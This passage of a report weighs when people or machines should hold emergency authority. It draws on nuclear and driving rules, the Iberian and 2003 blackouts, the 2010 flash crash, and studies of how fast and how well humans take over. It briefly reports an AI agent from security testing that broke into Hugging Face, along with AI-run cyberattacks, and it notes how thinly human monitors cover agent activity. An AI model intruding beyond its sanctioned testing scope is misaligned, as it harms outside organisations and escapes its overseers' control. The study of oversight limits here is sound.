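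### Reactors that wait for people and cars that stop without them

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that automatic emergency shutdown systems, which stop a process when instruments detect a hazard, are standard at refineries and chemical plants.

Nuclear engineers have specified how much time people should get. Britain's nuclear regulator expects a reactor's safety systems to cope for about 30 minutes before they need human help, and designers in several other countries follow a similar rule. A US standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets minimum times that a designer must allow before counting on an operator to act. Operators may act sooner if they understand the problem, but the plant's safety must not depend on a quick decision from someone who has just heard dozens of alarms. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor is designed to need no operator action for 72 hours after the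 accidents it must be able to withstand.

Stopping the nuclear reaction takes seconds, but it does not make the reactor safe, because the fuel still gives off about 6 percent of its full-power heat just after shutdown. In a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 180 megawatts. The automation therefore has to start pumps, open valves and keep water flowing as well. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down as intended after the earthquake, but their fuel melted because the tsunami disabled the cooling. The "one emergency decision" that people entrust to the machine in a nuclear plant is in practice a long series of actions that engineers chose and tested in advance.

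UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. When such a system reaches the limits of what it can handle, it signals the driver to take over and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the system switches on the hazard lights and brings the car to a stop. It normally waits at least 10 seconds after the signal before slowing down, but it can start slowing immediately if the car or the system has a severe fault. Once stopped, the car may not drive off until a person operates it.

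The regulation now allows speeds of up to 130 kilometers per hour. At that speed, a car travels about 360 meters during the 10 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 meters per second squared, the usual maximum for this maneuver, it needs another 9 seconds and 160 meters to stop. The system must therefore be able to drive for 19 seconds, over half a kilometer, after it detects that it needs help. A machine that fails without warning cannot do this, even if the rules require it.

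### When stopping does harm

An aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. Stopping a whole power grid means a blackout, and restarting it can take days because many power stations need outside electricity to start up. Even where a stop is possible, it can move the danger elsewhere. A car that halts in a motorway lane may cause a collision, and stalled robotaxis have blocked city streets. If a company's servers hold a hospital's medication records, blocking all changes would prevent nurses from recording doses they have given.

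Safe states are also temporary. A circling aircraft uses up its fuel, and a halted payroll system does serious damage once payday arrives. A halt helps only if people can understand the problem and act on it before the halt itself becomes the emergency. A halt that expires automatically suits a stock market, where trading is the normal state and buyers and sellers can protect themselves. It would be dangerous on the file servers, where the ransomware would start again after 15 minutes even if the analyst was still asleep.

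Supporters of halting reply that machines can often slow, isolate or disconnect part of a system when they cannot stop all of it. A pilot in trouble can climb and circle, and the grid relays in Section 3 cut off only some customers. The agent on the file servers could block changes from just the account that is renaming files, so nurses could keep recording doses from their own accounts.

Partial halts, such as blocking a single account, do less damage than a full halt, but they require the agent to judge what to block, which a full halt was meant to avoid. If an intruder controls five accounts and the agent finds only two, the attack continues after the agent has told the analyst that it is contained.

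## How fast cyberattacks, grid failures and market crashes unfold

All four positions rest on an assumption about how much time people have. If serious harm usually came within seconds of the first sign, an approval gate would be useless and a timed plan would have no time to divide. There would be much less reason to let a machine act alone if harm usually took hours. Records of real incidents often show both a slow phase and a fast one. In the slow phase, conditions worsen over minutes, hours or days, and a person could still step in. In the fast phase, each failure sets off the next too quickly for anyone to follow.

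When the slow phase ends depends on what people could still do. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, define a "Last Time To Decide" for every action, the latest moment at which it can begin and still take effect before the deadline:

last time to decide = deadline − lead time of the action

Suppose ransomware will reach a company's backups at 3:15 a.m. If disconnecting the servers takes 2 minutes, someone has to decide by 3:13. If the only way to disconnect them is to drive 40 minutes to the data center and unplug a cable, someone has to decide by 2:35, which may be before anything looks wrong.

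### Intrusions that spread in minutes

The figures on intrusion speed come from security companies, which investigate only their own customers' break-ins. These companies also sell products meant to stop break-ins, so they have a commercial reason to stress speed. They use different events to mark the start and end of the time they measure.

CrowdStrike (2026) reported that criminal intruders' breakout time, the time from first access to moving onto another system, averaged 29 minutes in 2025, down from about 48 the year before. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes of entry. A few very slow intrusions could raise the average well above the typical time.

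Some criminals specialize in getting into networks and pass the access on to a second group, which steals data or deploys ransomware. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, puts the median time from entry to this hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The first group now installs its partner's preferred malware during the initial infection, so nobody has to arrange a sale afterward. The second group may not use its access for some time, and the 22 seconds don't include that delay.

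Hand-offs are also fairly rare. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports them in 9 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. In one, the second group became active about 70 minutes after the infection, then destroyed backups and deployed ransomware. The analyst in Section 1, who needs 23 minutes, could have stopped the attack if somebody had treated a routine malware alert as urgent.

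Dwell time, the time from entry to detection, is far longer. Mandiant's median rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, and was 122 days for espionage. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reports a median of three days across 661 cases, mostly from organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Intruders tried to reach Active Directory, which controls accounts and permissions on many company networks, after a median of 3.4 hours.

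None of these figures measures the time budget, because an intruder can break out before any alarm sounds and hours before most of the damage is done. Another Sophos finding comes closer to measuring it. Stolen data typically left the network a little over three days after the attack began and less than two hours before the victim detected the attack. Mandiant found that in 44 percent of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the attack from the attacker.

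In 2022, Splunk, a maker of security software, timed how long ten families of ransomware took to encrypt nearly 100,000 files. The median was 43 minutes, and the fastest family took less than six.

Attackers also choose when to strike, and Sophos found that they deployed 88 percent of ransomware outside business hours. By its definition, those hours make up about 70 percent of the week, so chance alone would account for much of this. But in a separate count of 321 attacks, 37 percent started between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., more than twice the share expected by chance. An attack could therefore realistically start while an analyst is asleep.

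### Attacks that AI agents run

In September 2025, a group that MITRE describes as a likely Chinese espionage actor used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations. AI News reports that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, peaking at several operations a second, while people stepped in at four to six decision points per campaign. Waiting for human approval at those points presumably slowed the attackers down.

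Most intruders had not yet matched that group. Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and Sophos verified only one attacker's use of generative AI in its cases, a deepfake video.

In July 2026, a lone attacker used AI agents to carry out a cloud intrusion in 72 hours that would otherwise have taken weeks (Muncaster, *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, 2026). By September, agents had helped someone breach a company's network in under 10 hours (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*, 2026). ITPro describes a criminal group that ran a mass exploitation campaign in six hours.

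People still directed part of that work. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reported that Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack by criminals or spies. Google announced one on November 16, as Otto reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). The hackers' system compares widely used software before and after each security patch, infers which flaw the patch fixed, writes an attack and launches it against sites that haven't updated. No person took part at any stage of the intrusion, which seems to have targeted French media, entertainment and education websites.

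In July, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) traces the intrusion to security testing at OpenAI. Hugging Face said it detected and analyzed the attack largely with AI of its own.

The documented attacks with published durations took between 6 and 72 hours, many times longer than the analyst's 23 minutes. AI seems to have shortened the slow phase but not eliminated it. Still, a 10-hour attack that starts at 9 p.m. is over by 7 a.m., so a company can no longer count on the day shift to catch what the night shift missed. The speed also has a drawback for attackers. Google found that these tools leave noisy traces, which give defenders an earlier usable sign of an attack if those traces are being monitored.

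Defenders also have less time before an intrusion. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) examines flaws for which someone had published a working demonstration of an attack. In the first half of 2026, 88 percent of the exploitation it observed came within 48 hours of the demonstration's publication. Sophos found a much longer delay in its 2025 cases, with a median of 322 days between the release of a patch and exploitation of the flaw it fixed. The gap may arise partly because the figures cover different periods and count from different events, and partly because of Sophos's smaller customers, some of whom had left old flaws unpatched for years.

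### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity in less than half a minute. In its 2026 final report, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributed the blackout to many interacting causes. The main one was an uncontrolled rise in voltage, which had never before blacked out a large part of Europe.

Voltage, like frequency, has to stay within limits. When it climbs too high, conventional power plants and devices called shunt reactors can lower it. Solar farms supplied much of Spain's power that day, and most of them did little to regulate voltage.

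At 12:03 p.m., power and voltage started swinging back and forth across the grid, and this lasted about four minutes. A second series of swings began at 12:19. Operators responded to both by reducing exports to France, switching more lines into service and changing how a direct-current link to France worked. The swings died down, but these measures also left the grid closer to its upper voltage limit, because lightly loaded lines push voltage up. The Spanish operators also had to switch their shunt reactors by hand.

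According to the Spanish government's inquiry, the grid operator Red Eléctrica also looked for another conventional plant in the south to help hold voltage down. The quickest one needed about an hour and a half to start. To have it running before the collapse at 12:33, Red Eléctrica would have had to decide by about 11:03, an hour before the first swing. A plant scheduled for the job had been reported unavailable the evening before, and Red Eléctrica had not replaced it.

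Voltage rose quickly after 12:32. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off the solar and wind farms behind it, and more plants near Badajoz disconnected at 12:33:16. Each loss raised the voltage further, so protective devices disconnected more plants. Frequency then fell, and relays began cutting off customers as designed (Section 3). Cutting off customers helps when power is short, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage. The grid had collapsed by 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected.

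Fixed-rule automation held all the authority during those 27 seconds. Each protective device was designed to protect its own plant, and together they brought down the grid. Giving machines more authority would have helped only if some had been set up to protect the whole system, for example by automatically switching in reactors as voltage rose.

### The US-Canada blackout of August 2003

Unlike the Iberian operators, operators at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy didn't know something was wrong on August 14, 2003, because their alarm software had failed without warning shortly after 2:14 p.m. Their screens still showed a grid that seemed normal. The regional coordinator, responsible for monitoring several utilities, also had trouble with its diagnostic tools that afternoon.

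At 3:05 a high-voltage line sagged into an overgrown tree and disconnected. Two more lines disconnected at 3:32 and 3:41, each shifting its load onto the lines that remained. A neighboring utility had called the operators at 2:32 about a line that had briefly tripped, and customers called about odd voltages. Without alarms, the operators gave these calls too little weight.

Investigators on the US-Canadian task force concluded that, by the time people began to realize the danger, only cutting off a large part of the demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and that by 3:46 even this may have been too late. At 4:05:57 the loss of one more line started an uncontrollable cascade. By the time it ended at about 4:13, 50 million people had lost power.

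FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to cut off power to customers and nearly an hour and a half to do so, but their alarms had failed and they did not understand the state of the grid. A faster decision-maker relying on the same alarms would have done no better, though automatic relays that measured voltage directly at the substations might have.

### The market crash of May 6, 2010

Stocks had been falling all day over Greece's debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a US mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. According to the SEC and the CFTC, the company had set the program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size, in which people had set part of the pace, had taken more than five hours.

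High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, absorbed much of the selling at first, then began passing the contracts among themselves. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. Futures prices fell 3 percent between 2:41 and 2:44. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The five-second pause at 2:45:28 (Section 5) ended the fall in futures, though prices of many individual stocks stayed chaotic until about 3 p.m.

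Someone at the fund company could have stopped the program during its first nine minutes, but a regulator watching at 2:35 would have had trouble seeing the other causes and knowing whom to call. CME Group disputed that the program was to blame, since it accounted for a small part of the day's trading. Five years later, US authorities alleged that a trader in London had also been pushing prices down that day with large orders he intended to cancel before they were filled.

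### Assigning authority before the fast phase

The last column of this table involves judgment, because investigators can only estimate what an intervention would have achieved.

| Incident | Slow phase | Fast phase | Last point at which a person could have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | 30 minutes from the first swings | 27 seconds | About 11:03 a.m. to start another plant; perhaps just before 12:32 p.m. to switch reactors |
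| US-Canada blackout, 2003 | Nearly 2 hours from the alarm failure | About 7 minutes | Around 3:46 p.m. or earlier, by cutting off customers near Cleveland and Akron |
| Market crash, 2010 | 9 minutes from the start of the program | About 4 minutes in futures | Roughly 2:41 p.m., by stopping the program |
| Typical ransomware attack (Sophos, Splunk) | About 3 days | 6 to 43 minutes of encryption | Just before encryption starts, often at night |
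| Data theft through a stolen account, 2026 (CrowdStrike) | None inside the network | Under 5 minutes | Before the attackers took over the account |

Four of the five have a slow phase longer than the fast phase. This supports a compromise between the positions, in which people could use the slow phase to decide who will act in the fast one, even if they can't yet tell what is wrong. At 12:22 p.m., Spain's operators knew the grid was behaving strangely, though not that it would collapse in 11 minutes. If their equipment had allowed it, they could have let automatic controls switch reactors for the next two hours.

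Most warning signs are false alarms. Suppose a grid sees such swings 50 times a year but collapses only once in 20 years, so that one warning in 1,000 is followed by a collapse. No operator could justify blacking out a city on that evidence, but giving a machine temporary authority does almost no harm unless the machine then acts wrongly.

The compromise fails when nobody notices the slow phase, as in Ohio. Based on the intrusion figures, this appears to be common in cyberattacks, and more staff may not fix it. CrowdStrike's threat-hunting service gets more than 14 million leads a day and sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or one for every 140,000 leads. Software therefore has to do most of the detection before a person can assign anything. AI agents also trigger leads at 2.5 times the rate people do, which makes real warnings harder to pick out.

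It also fails when the slow phase happens outside the organization. The last row of the table describes a criminal group that tricked employees by telephone, took over their accounts and stole data in under five minutes. The group had probably prepared for much longer, but the victims could not have seen that. Once such an attack becomes visible, people have too little time to set the machine's limits, so they have to set them before any sign of trouble.

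In Spain, operators acted during the slow phase and may have made things worse. Their measures suited the swings they could see but added to the voltage problem that caused the collapse. They had time to act, but half an hour was too short to understand what was happening. A person who misdiagnoses an incident could likewise give authority to the wrong machine.

The choice of cases also makes the idea look stronger. Famous disasters get the most thorough investigations, while an attack that software blocked after four seconds leaves no official timeline. And investigators who know how a disaster ended can nearly always find earlier signs of it.

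### AI in grid control rooms

If the slow phase is when people can still make a difference, AI might help them most by making that phase easier to understand. Mussi and colleagues, some of whom work for the French and Dutch grid operators RTE and TenneT, report that grid engineers have limited access to automated assistants today. The engineers think of possible remedies from experience, then check each one in a simulation. They can reroute power, change plant output, limit consumption or draw on batteries, so there are far more combinations than anyone can try by hand.

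The industry has proposed an AI assistant to help operators manage congestion, which occurs when power lines approach their limits. The assistant would recommend actions in real time and learn from the operator's responses, but the operator would keep the authority to decide. An overloaded line heats up and sags until protection disconnects it, so the recommendation must arrive while there is still time to decide. Existing rules name a lead operator in advance for problems that cross regions, so it would be clear whom the assistant should advise.

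Much of the testing so far has been in simulation. RTE has run public competitions in which AI agents manage a simulated grid through line failures and surges in demand. TenneT has also tried a tool that gives its planners day-ahead suggestions for rerouting power around expected congestion.

Sharma and Pursiainen would go further and allow full automation where people are physically too slow, as in balancing a grid within milliseconds. Fixed-rule controls suit such work better than an AI agent that has to reason about what to do. In Spain, an agent would have been little help after 12:32:57. It could have been more useful at 10 a.m., when there was still time to start another plant, by warning that the south had too few plants able to control voltage.

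### What data would settle the dispute

Nobody can yet say how often the time budget is too short for people, because few records show both when it started and when it ran out. For each incident, investigators would need to record when the first usable sign appeared, when a person noticed it, and the deadline for deciding on each available action. Grid investigators can already do most of this, because instruments across Europe timestamp their measurements using synchronized clocks. Security companies would have to publish full distributions instead of averages and fastest cases, report day and night separately, and keep their methods consistent. CrowdStrike's threat-hunting report now counts automated attacks as well as manual ones, which makes it harder to compare with earlier years.

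The records would also have to include near misses and false alarms. If grids often swing and recover, or if most suspicious logins are harmless, a long slow phase is less useful than it looks in hindsight. A body without products to sell, such as a regulator or a group of insurers, could collect these cases from many organizations using one set of definitions.

A company can use the logs of its last 50 serious alerts to mark when the first usable sign appeared in each and the latest point at which a decision could still have helped. It can then compare the gap between those times with how long staff on that shift took to respond. If the gap was longer than the response time in 27 of 30 daytime alerts but only 4 of 20 at night, the company should probably keep decisions with people during the day and authorize the machine to act first at night.

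## How quickly and how well people take over

A company that compares its time budgets with its staff's response times has to decide what counts as a response. The analyst in Section 1 picks up the phone after 4 minutes but doesn't understand the attack until minute 16. If the company counts picking up the phone as a response, it will badly underestimate how long it takes to get an informed decision.

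Researchers have measured takeover most often in cars, where people take over from a driving system with a narrow task. Their results are quite informative about people, but less so about how hard it is to take over from an AI agent.

### Two or three seconds to the first action

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time in these studies runs from a critical event, or from the car's request for help, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The slowest group did not need to respond quickly, because the car gave them a 60-second countdown.

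The table shows how much the mean changed when researchers varied one condition within a study.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 |
| A visual task with both hands free | +0.29 |
| A request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 |
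| Any request, compared with none | −0.58 |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 |

The rows for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of signal are each based on five or fewer studies. Age had no clear effect, perhaps because older drivers compensate by driving more cautiously.

A later meta-analysis of 51 studies also found that people take over faster when they receive a request, and that takeover time rises by 1.8 percent for each extra second in the time budget. But it linked urgent requests to slower takeovers and heavy traffic to faster ones, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found. Such effects are hard to isolate because the studies differ in so many ways at once.

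### Why averages hide the dangerous cases

A few people take far longer to take over than the rest. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) warn that a time budget based on the mean leaves these people too little time. As an invented example, suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. About 2 percent of drivers would exceed a 7-second budget, even though it is more than twice the mean, and about 3 in 1,000 would exceed a 10-second budget.

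The slowest responses are probably worse than the published figures suggest because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the reported means leave out drivers who never reacted. They also found that groups with a slower average varied more, so a condition that adds a second to the mean may add several to the slowest responses. They decline to recommend a safe time budget because crashes can depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

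Most participants also had advantages that a real driver may lack. They knew they were in an experiment and often took over several times in one session, and their second attempt was about a second faster than their first. However, only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and participants in a simulator risked nothing by responding slowly, which could have made them slower than real drivers. In 1,143 real-car takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds, but these drivers were in test programs and watching for trouble, so the reports don't settle how quickly ordinary drivers take over.

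### Holding the wheel without having control

Drivers take longer to regain steady control of a car than to start braking or steering. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. This helps explain why the estimates in Section 1 run as high as 40 seconds, even though drivers first brake or steer in less than three seconds on average.

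*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study in which some participants pressed the brake but did nothing else to avoid a collision. Two other studies it cites found that drivers could hardly regain stable control in some situations, and recommended that the car stop by itself without asking the driver for help.

Evidence from ordinary roads supports the distinction between acting and having control. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, who were supervising cars that steered and controlled speed themselves. They excluded planned maneuvers, such as turns and stops at red lights, and analyzed 6,206 of the remaining takeovers. In 65.6 percent of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged.

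In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou tracked the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) and found that in 78.5 percent of these cases it fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. They estimate that about a quarter of the conflicts had still not eased after five seconds. Some of this delay is physical, since brakes need time to slow a car. Nobody knows what would have happened if the system had stayed on. But these drivers were supervising the car and often chose when to take over, so a driver who has been watching a film will probably do no better.

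A fast response can be a sign of a poor one. In the meta-analysis of 51 studies, shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and steering, more drifting within the lane and moderately more crashes. Urgent situations may cause both the faster takeovers and the crashes, but a company that rewards analysts only for answering quickly could still encourage poor responses.

Several earlier studies found that drivers with better situation awareness took over better. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) studied 466 takeovers by 57 drivers in a simulator and found that awareness mainly helped predict how quickly drivers reacted. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, meaning how far a driver's ability exceeded the demands of the task. Drivers rated their own awareness,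 capacity and performance in the same questionnaire, which may have inflated the links among them, though the researchers also used eye tracking and driving data. If the finding carries over to security incidents, an analyst could understand an attack well and still handle it badly because four other alerts are open.

### Why people take longer when they have longer

In driving research, the time budget usually starts when the car asks for help, so designers can lengthen it by having the car ask earlier. Drivers then respond more slowly but often perform better, possibly because they still have more time for the maneuver. In one experiment in the 2026 review, drivers with 5 seconds available took 2.10 seconds on average to act, which left 2.90 seconds for the maneuver. With 7 seconds available, they took 2.89 seconds and had 4.11 left.

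Zhang and colleagues distinguish how fast drivers can take over from how fast they need to. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and sits up before touching the wheel. A low average takeover time is therefore a poor design target, because a company could achieve it by alerting drivers so late that they have no time to think.

Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the time budget for taking over grows beyond what the driver needs, then get worse. If the request comes too early, drivers may see nothing wrong and treat it as a false alarm.

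An adaptive time budget tries to give each driver the right amount:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left to complete the maneuver after the driver first acts. The car would predict the takeover time from the traffic and the driver's hand position and gaze, then decide how early to ask the driver to take over. A driver holding a phone on a busy road would get an earlier request than one watching an empty road.

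In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) looked for the best buffer, meaning the time left before a collision once the driver reacts. They had 57 drivers each take over nine times in a simulator. Safety and comfort were best with buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds. However, the car always asked for help 7 seconds before a collision, so only drivers who reacted within 1 to 2 seconds had buffers that long. The experiment therefore can't show whether the longer buffer helped or whether quick drivers were simply better. Varying the warning time for the same drivers could separate the two explanations.

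A security team could adapt its warnings in the same way. If the analyst is asleep, the team's AI agent could phone earlier, on weaker evidence than it would need to interrupt someone at a desk. This would cause more false alarms at night, which may teach the analyst to ignore the phone. An earlier call is also possible only if the attack leaves an earlier sign.

### Surprise and fading skills

Pilots train for emergencies far more than drivers do, but surprise still impairs them. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle and surprise* describes an experiment by Casner and colleagues, who exposed 18 pilots to an aerodynamic stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff. The pilots responded more slowly and followed the correct procedure less well when the event came as a surprise. Success in a drill that people expect is therefore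 weak evidence of how they will perform in a real incident.

Startle is a separate reaction, an involuntary jolt in response to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* reports a study in which pilots faced simulated in-flight events while also responding to sounds. A stronger startle went with slower responses to the sounds, which suggests that startle briefly uses up attention. But the most startling scenarios did not reliably slow pilots the most, perhaps because workload mattered more. The crew of Air France 447 (Section 10) had to take over and fly by hand just as their instruments became confusing.

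The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why even experienced people may take over badly. Designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but still rely on them for the tasks that could not be automated, including taking over when the automation fails. Skills deteriorate without use, so experts who have spent years monitoring may have lost their expertise. Takeovers also tend to happen when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

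Bainbridge was writing about fixed-rule industrial automation, and she argued from existing research without testing the whole argument herself. Later evidence partly supports her argument. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practiced. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and noticing that an instrument had failed.

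Modern AI may have a similar effect. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find polyps in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4 percent of the time before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

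For a security team, mental skills matter most. Disconnecting a server can be as simple as clicking a button, but an analyst who has let an agent investigate every alert for two years may have forgotten what normal network activity looks like.

### Minutes in control rooms and on call

A driver can look up and see the road, while a plant operator has to work out the state of the process from instruments. Bainbridge reported that operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They were taking over a plant that was working normally, so the 30 minutes that British nuclear designers allow before relying on operators (Section 5) seems reasonable rather than generous.

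On-call engineers, who repair online services when an alarm sounds, also spend most of a routine incident finding out what is wrong. *Agentic Observability* (2026) reports how long it took to fix one kind of fault in Adobe's online shopping systems, an error in a piece of web content. An engineer needed 5 to 8 minutes to find the faulty piece in the logs, 1 to 2 minutes to identify which version and language it affected, and 1 to 2 minutes to correct and republish it. Diagnosis took 6 to 10 of the 7 to 12 minutes. Adobe's AI agents can do the same diagnosis in under two minutes, and the engineer then makes the correction.

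This was a familiar fault with a known remedy, so an unfamiliar attack could take much longer. The analyst in Section 1 may therefore need more than 12 minutes to log in and read the evidence.

Preparation can shorten this work considerably. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) cites a report from Google that a good playbook, a written guide to handling a particular kind of incident, cuts average repair time to about a third. It also identifies missing knowledge about the system as a leading cause of delay.

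In a survey of developers, *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), 40.6 percent of the 101 who answered about infrastructure wanted AI to help them get oriented in an incident, for example by identifying recent changes that might have caused it. They still wanted a person to approve any change to a live system. An agent that speeds up diagnosis makes human authority more practical, provided its diagnosis is right.

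### Understanding what an AI agent has done

An analyst who takes over an incident from an AI agent has to understand the agent's actions as well as the attack. The agent may have isolated three servers, ruled out the backup job for a bad reason and be halfway through changing passwords. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how long a person needs to take over such work during a live incident. The nearest studies, all from 2026, timed people reviewing finished work or checking code.

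In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered a question correctly. They took just under four minutes per task on average and were right 73 percent of the time. An interface that listed the agent's assumptions and linked them to evidence saved about 12 seconds and raised accuracy to 77 percent, a difference too small to mean much with only 12 participants. When people wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new interface than with the old one. The tasks might have taken longer without the study's soft limit of five minutes.

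In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people looked up facts about longer agent runs, such as which files the agent had produced. They took 145 seconds per question with a standard interface and 90 with a new one, and made fewer mistakes with the new one. The researchers wrote 14 or 15 questions about each run. At these speeds, answering all of them would take about 35 minutes with the standard interface and 22 with the new one, even though the questions showed people where to look.

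Checking an agent's work properly seems to take about twice as long as checking it badly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people were given programming tasks in which a coding agent sometimes left a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. In 79 percent of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An analyst who says "I've got it" after six minutes may therefore believe it and be wrong.

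Extra time does not guarantee understanding, since people who find a defect also spend time repairing it. But Dissanayake and colleagues also found that people who resolved defects went longer without typing, which could reflect reading and thinking. A system that takes authority back from analysts because they have stopped typing might interrupt reading and thinking that it should protect.

Commercial products mostly try to solve this problem by passing on more information. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes customer-service agents from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce that give a human colleague the conversation history or a summary, but the products' documentation mentions no check that the colleague has understood it. A good summary probably helps. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), AI agents that took over another agent's unfinished programming task needed fewer steps when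 they received a record of the earlier work, and short notes gave most of the same benefit. However, AI agents can read a long log far faster than a person can.

The volume of agent work also makes it harder for people to take over. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. If each record took four minutes, as in the web-browsing study, reviewing them all would require about 167 full-time employees. People who have reviewed almost none of an agent's earlier work will know little about it when they suddenly have to take over.

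### What the results mean for the four positions

The case for keeping decisions with people is strongest when the time budget is at least tens of minutes and someone is awake, well rested and in practice. Playbooks and better summaries can make human decisions workable in somewhat faster incidents. Bainbridge's argument is also a reason to let people handle some incidents that a machine could handle, since they will otherwise be unprepared for the ones it can't. An organization that argues for keeping decisions with people has to show that its slowest responders can reach an informed decision in time.

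Supporters of machine-first action can point out that even attentive drivers often lose safety margin in the first seconds after taking over, and that reading an agent's work takes minutes. When the fast phase of an incident lasts 27 seconds, as in the Iberian blackout, no realistic improvement in alarms or training will give a person time to understand it. These human limits are not evidence that the machine would decide correctly. Machine-first action also gives people less practice, so a company that adopts it needs regular drills, some of them unannounced.

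These results suggest that a timed plan shouldn't treat a person's decision as equally good whenever it comes. The calculation in Section 4 valued every decision by the analyst at 100 points. On that basis, giving the analyst five minutes before the agent took over was worth 84.3 points, compared with 80 for letting the agent act at once. If an answer within five minutes is mostly a guess worth only 70 points, the plan's value falls to 72.5, and the agent should act immediately. A company therefore needs to measure both how soon its analysts reply and how the quality of their decisions changes with the time they spend.

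Halting can give people minutes instead of seconds. The routine fault at Adobe would fit within a 15-minute halt, though a review of a long agent run might not. When drivers can barely regain control, stopping the car may be safer than asking them to try, and UN Regulation 157 already requires a stop if they don't respond.

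## Whether human approval catches machine errors

An analyst who answers in time helps only if they refuse the right requests. So even where the law requires human oversight, the value of an approval gate depends on *d*, the share of the machine's mistakes that the analyst stops (Section 2).

### Automation bias and complacency

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. An analyst with this bias might approve isolating a server because the agent recommended it, even though the logs on the screen point to a backup job. Complacency is a lapse of attention, as when the analyst stops opening the logs after months of correct recommendations. Both can make people accept a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem the machine never flagged. An approval gate can catch only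 wrong recommendations, because an attack the agent misses produces no approval request.

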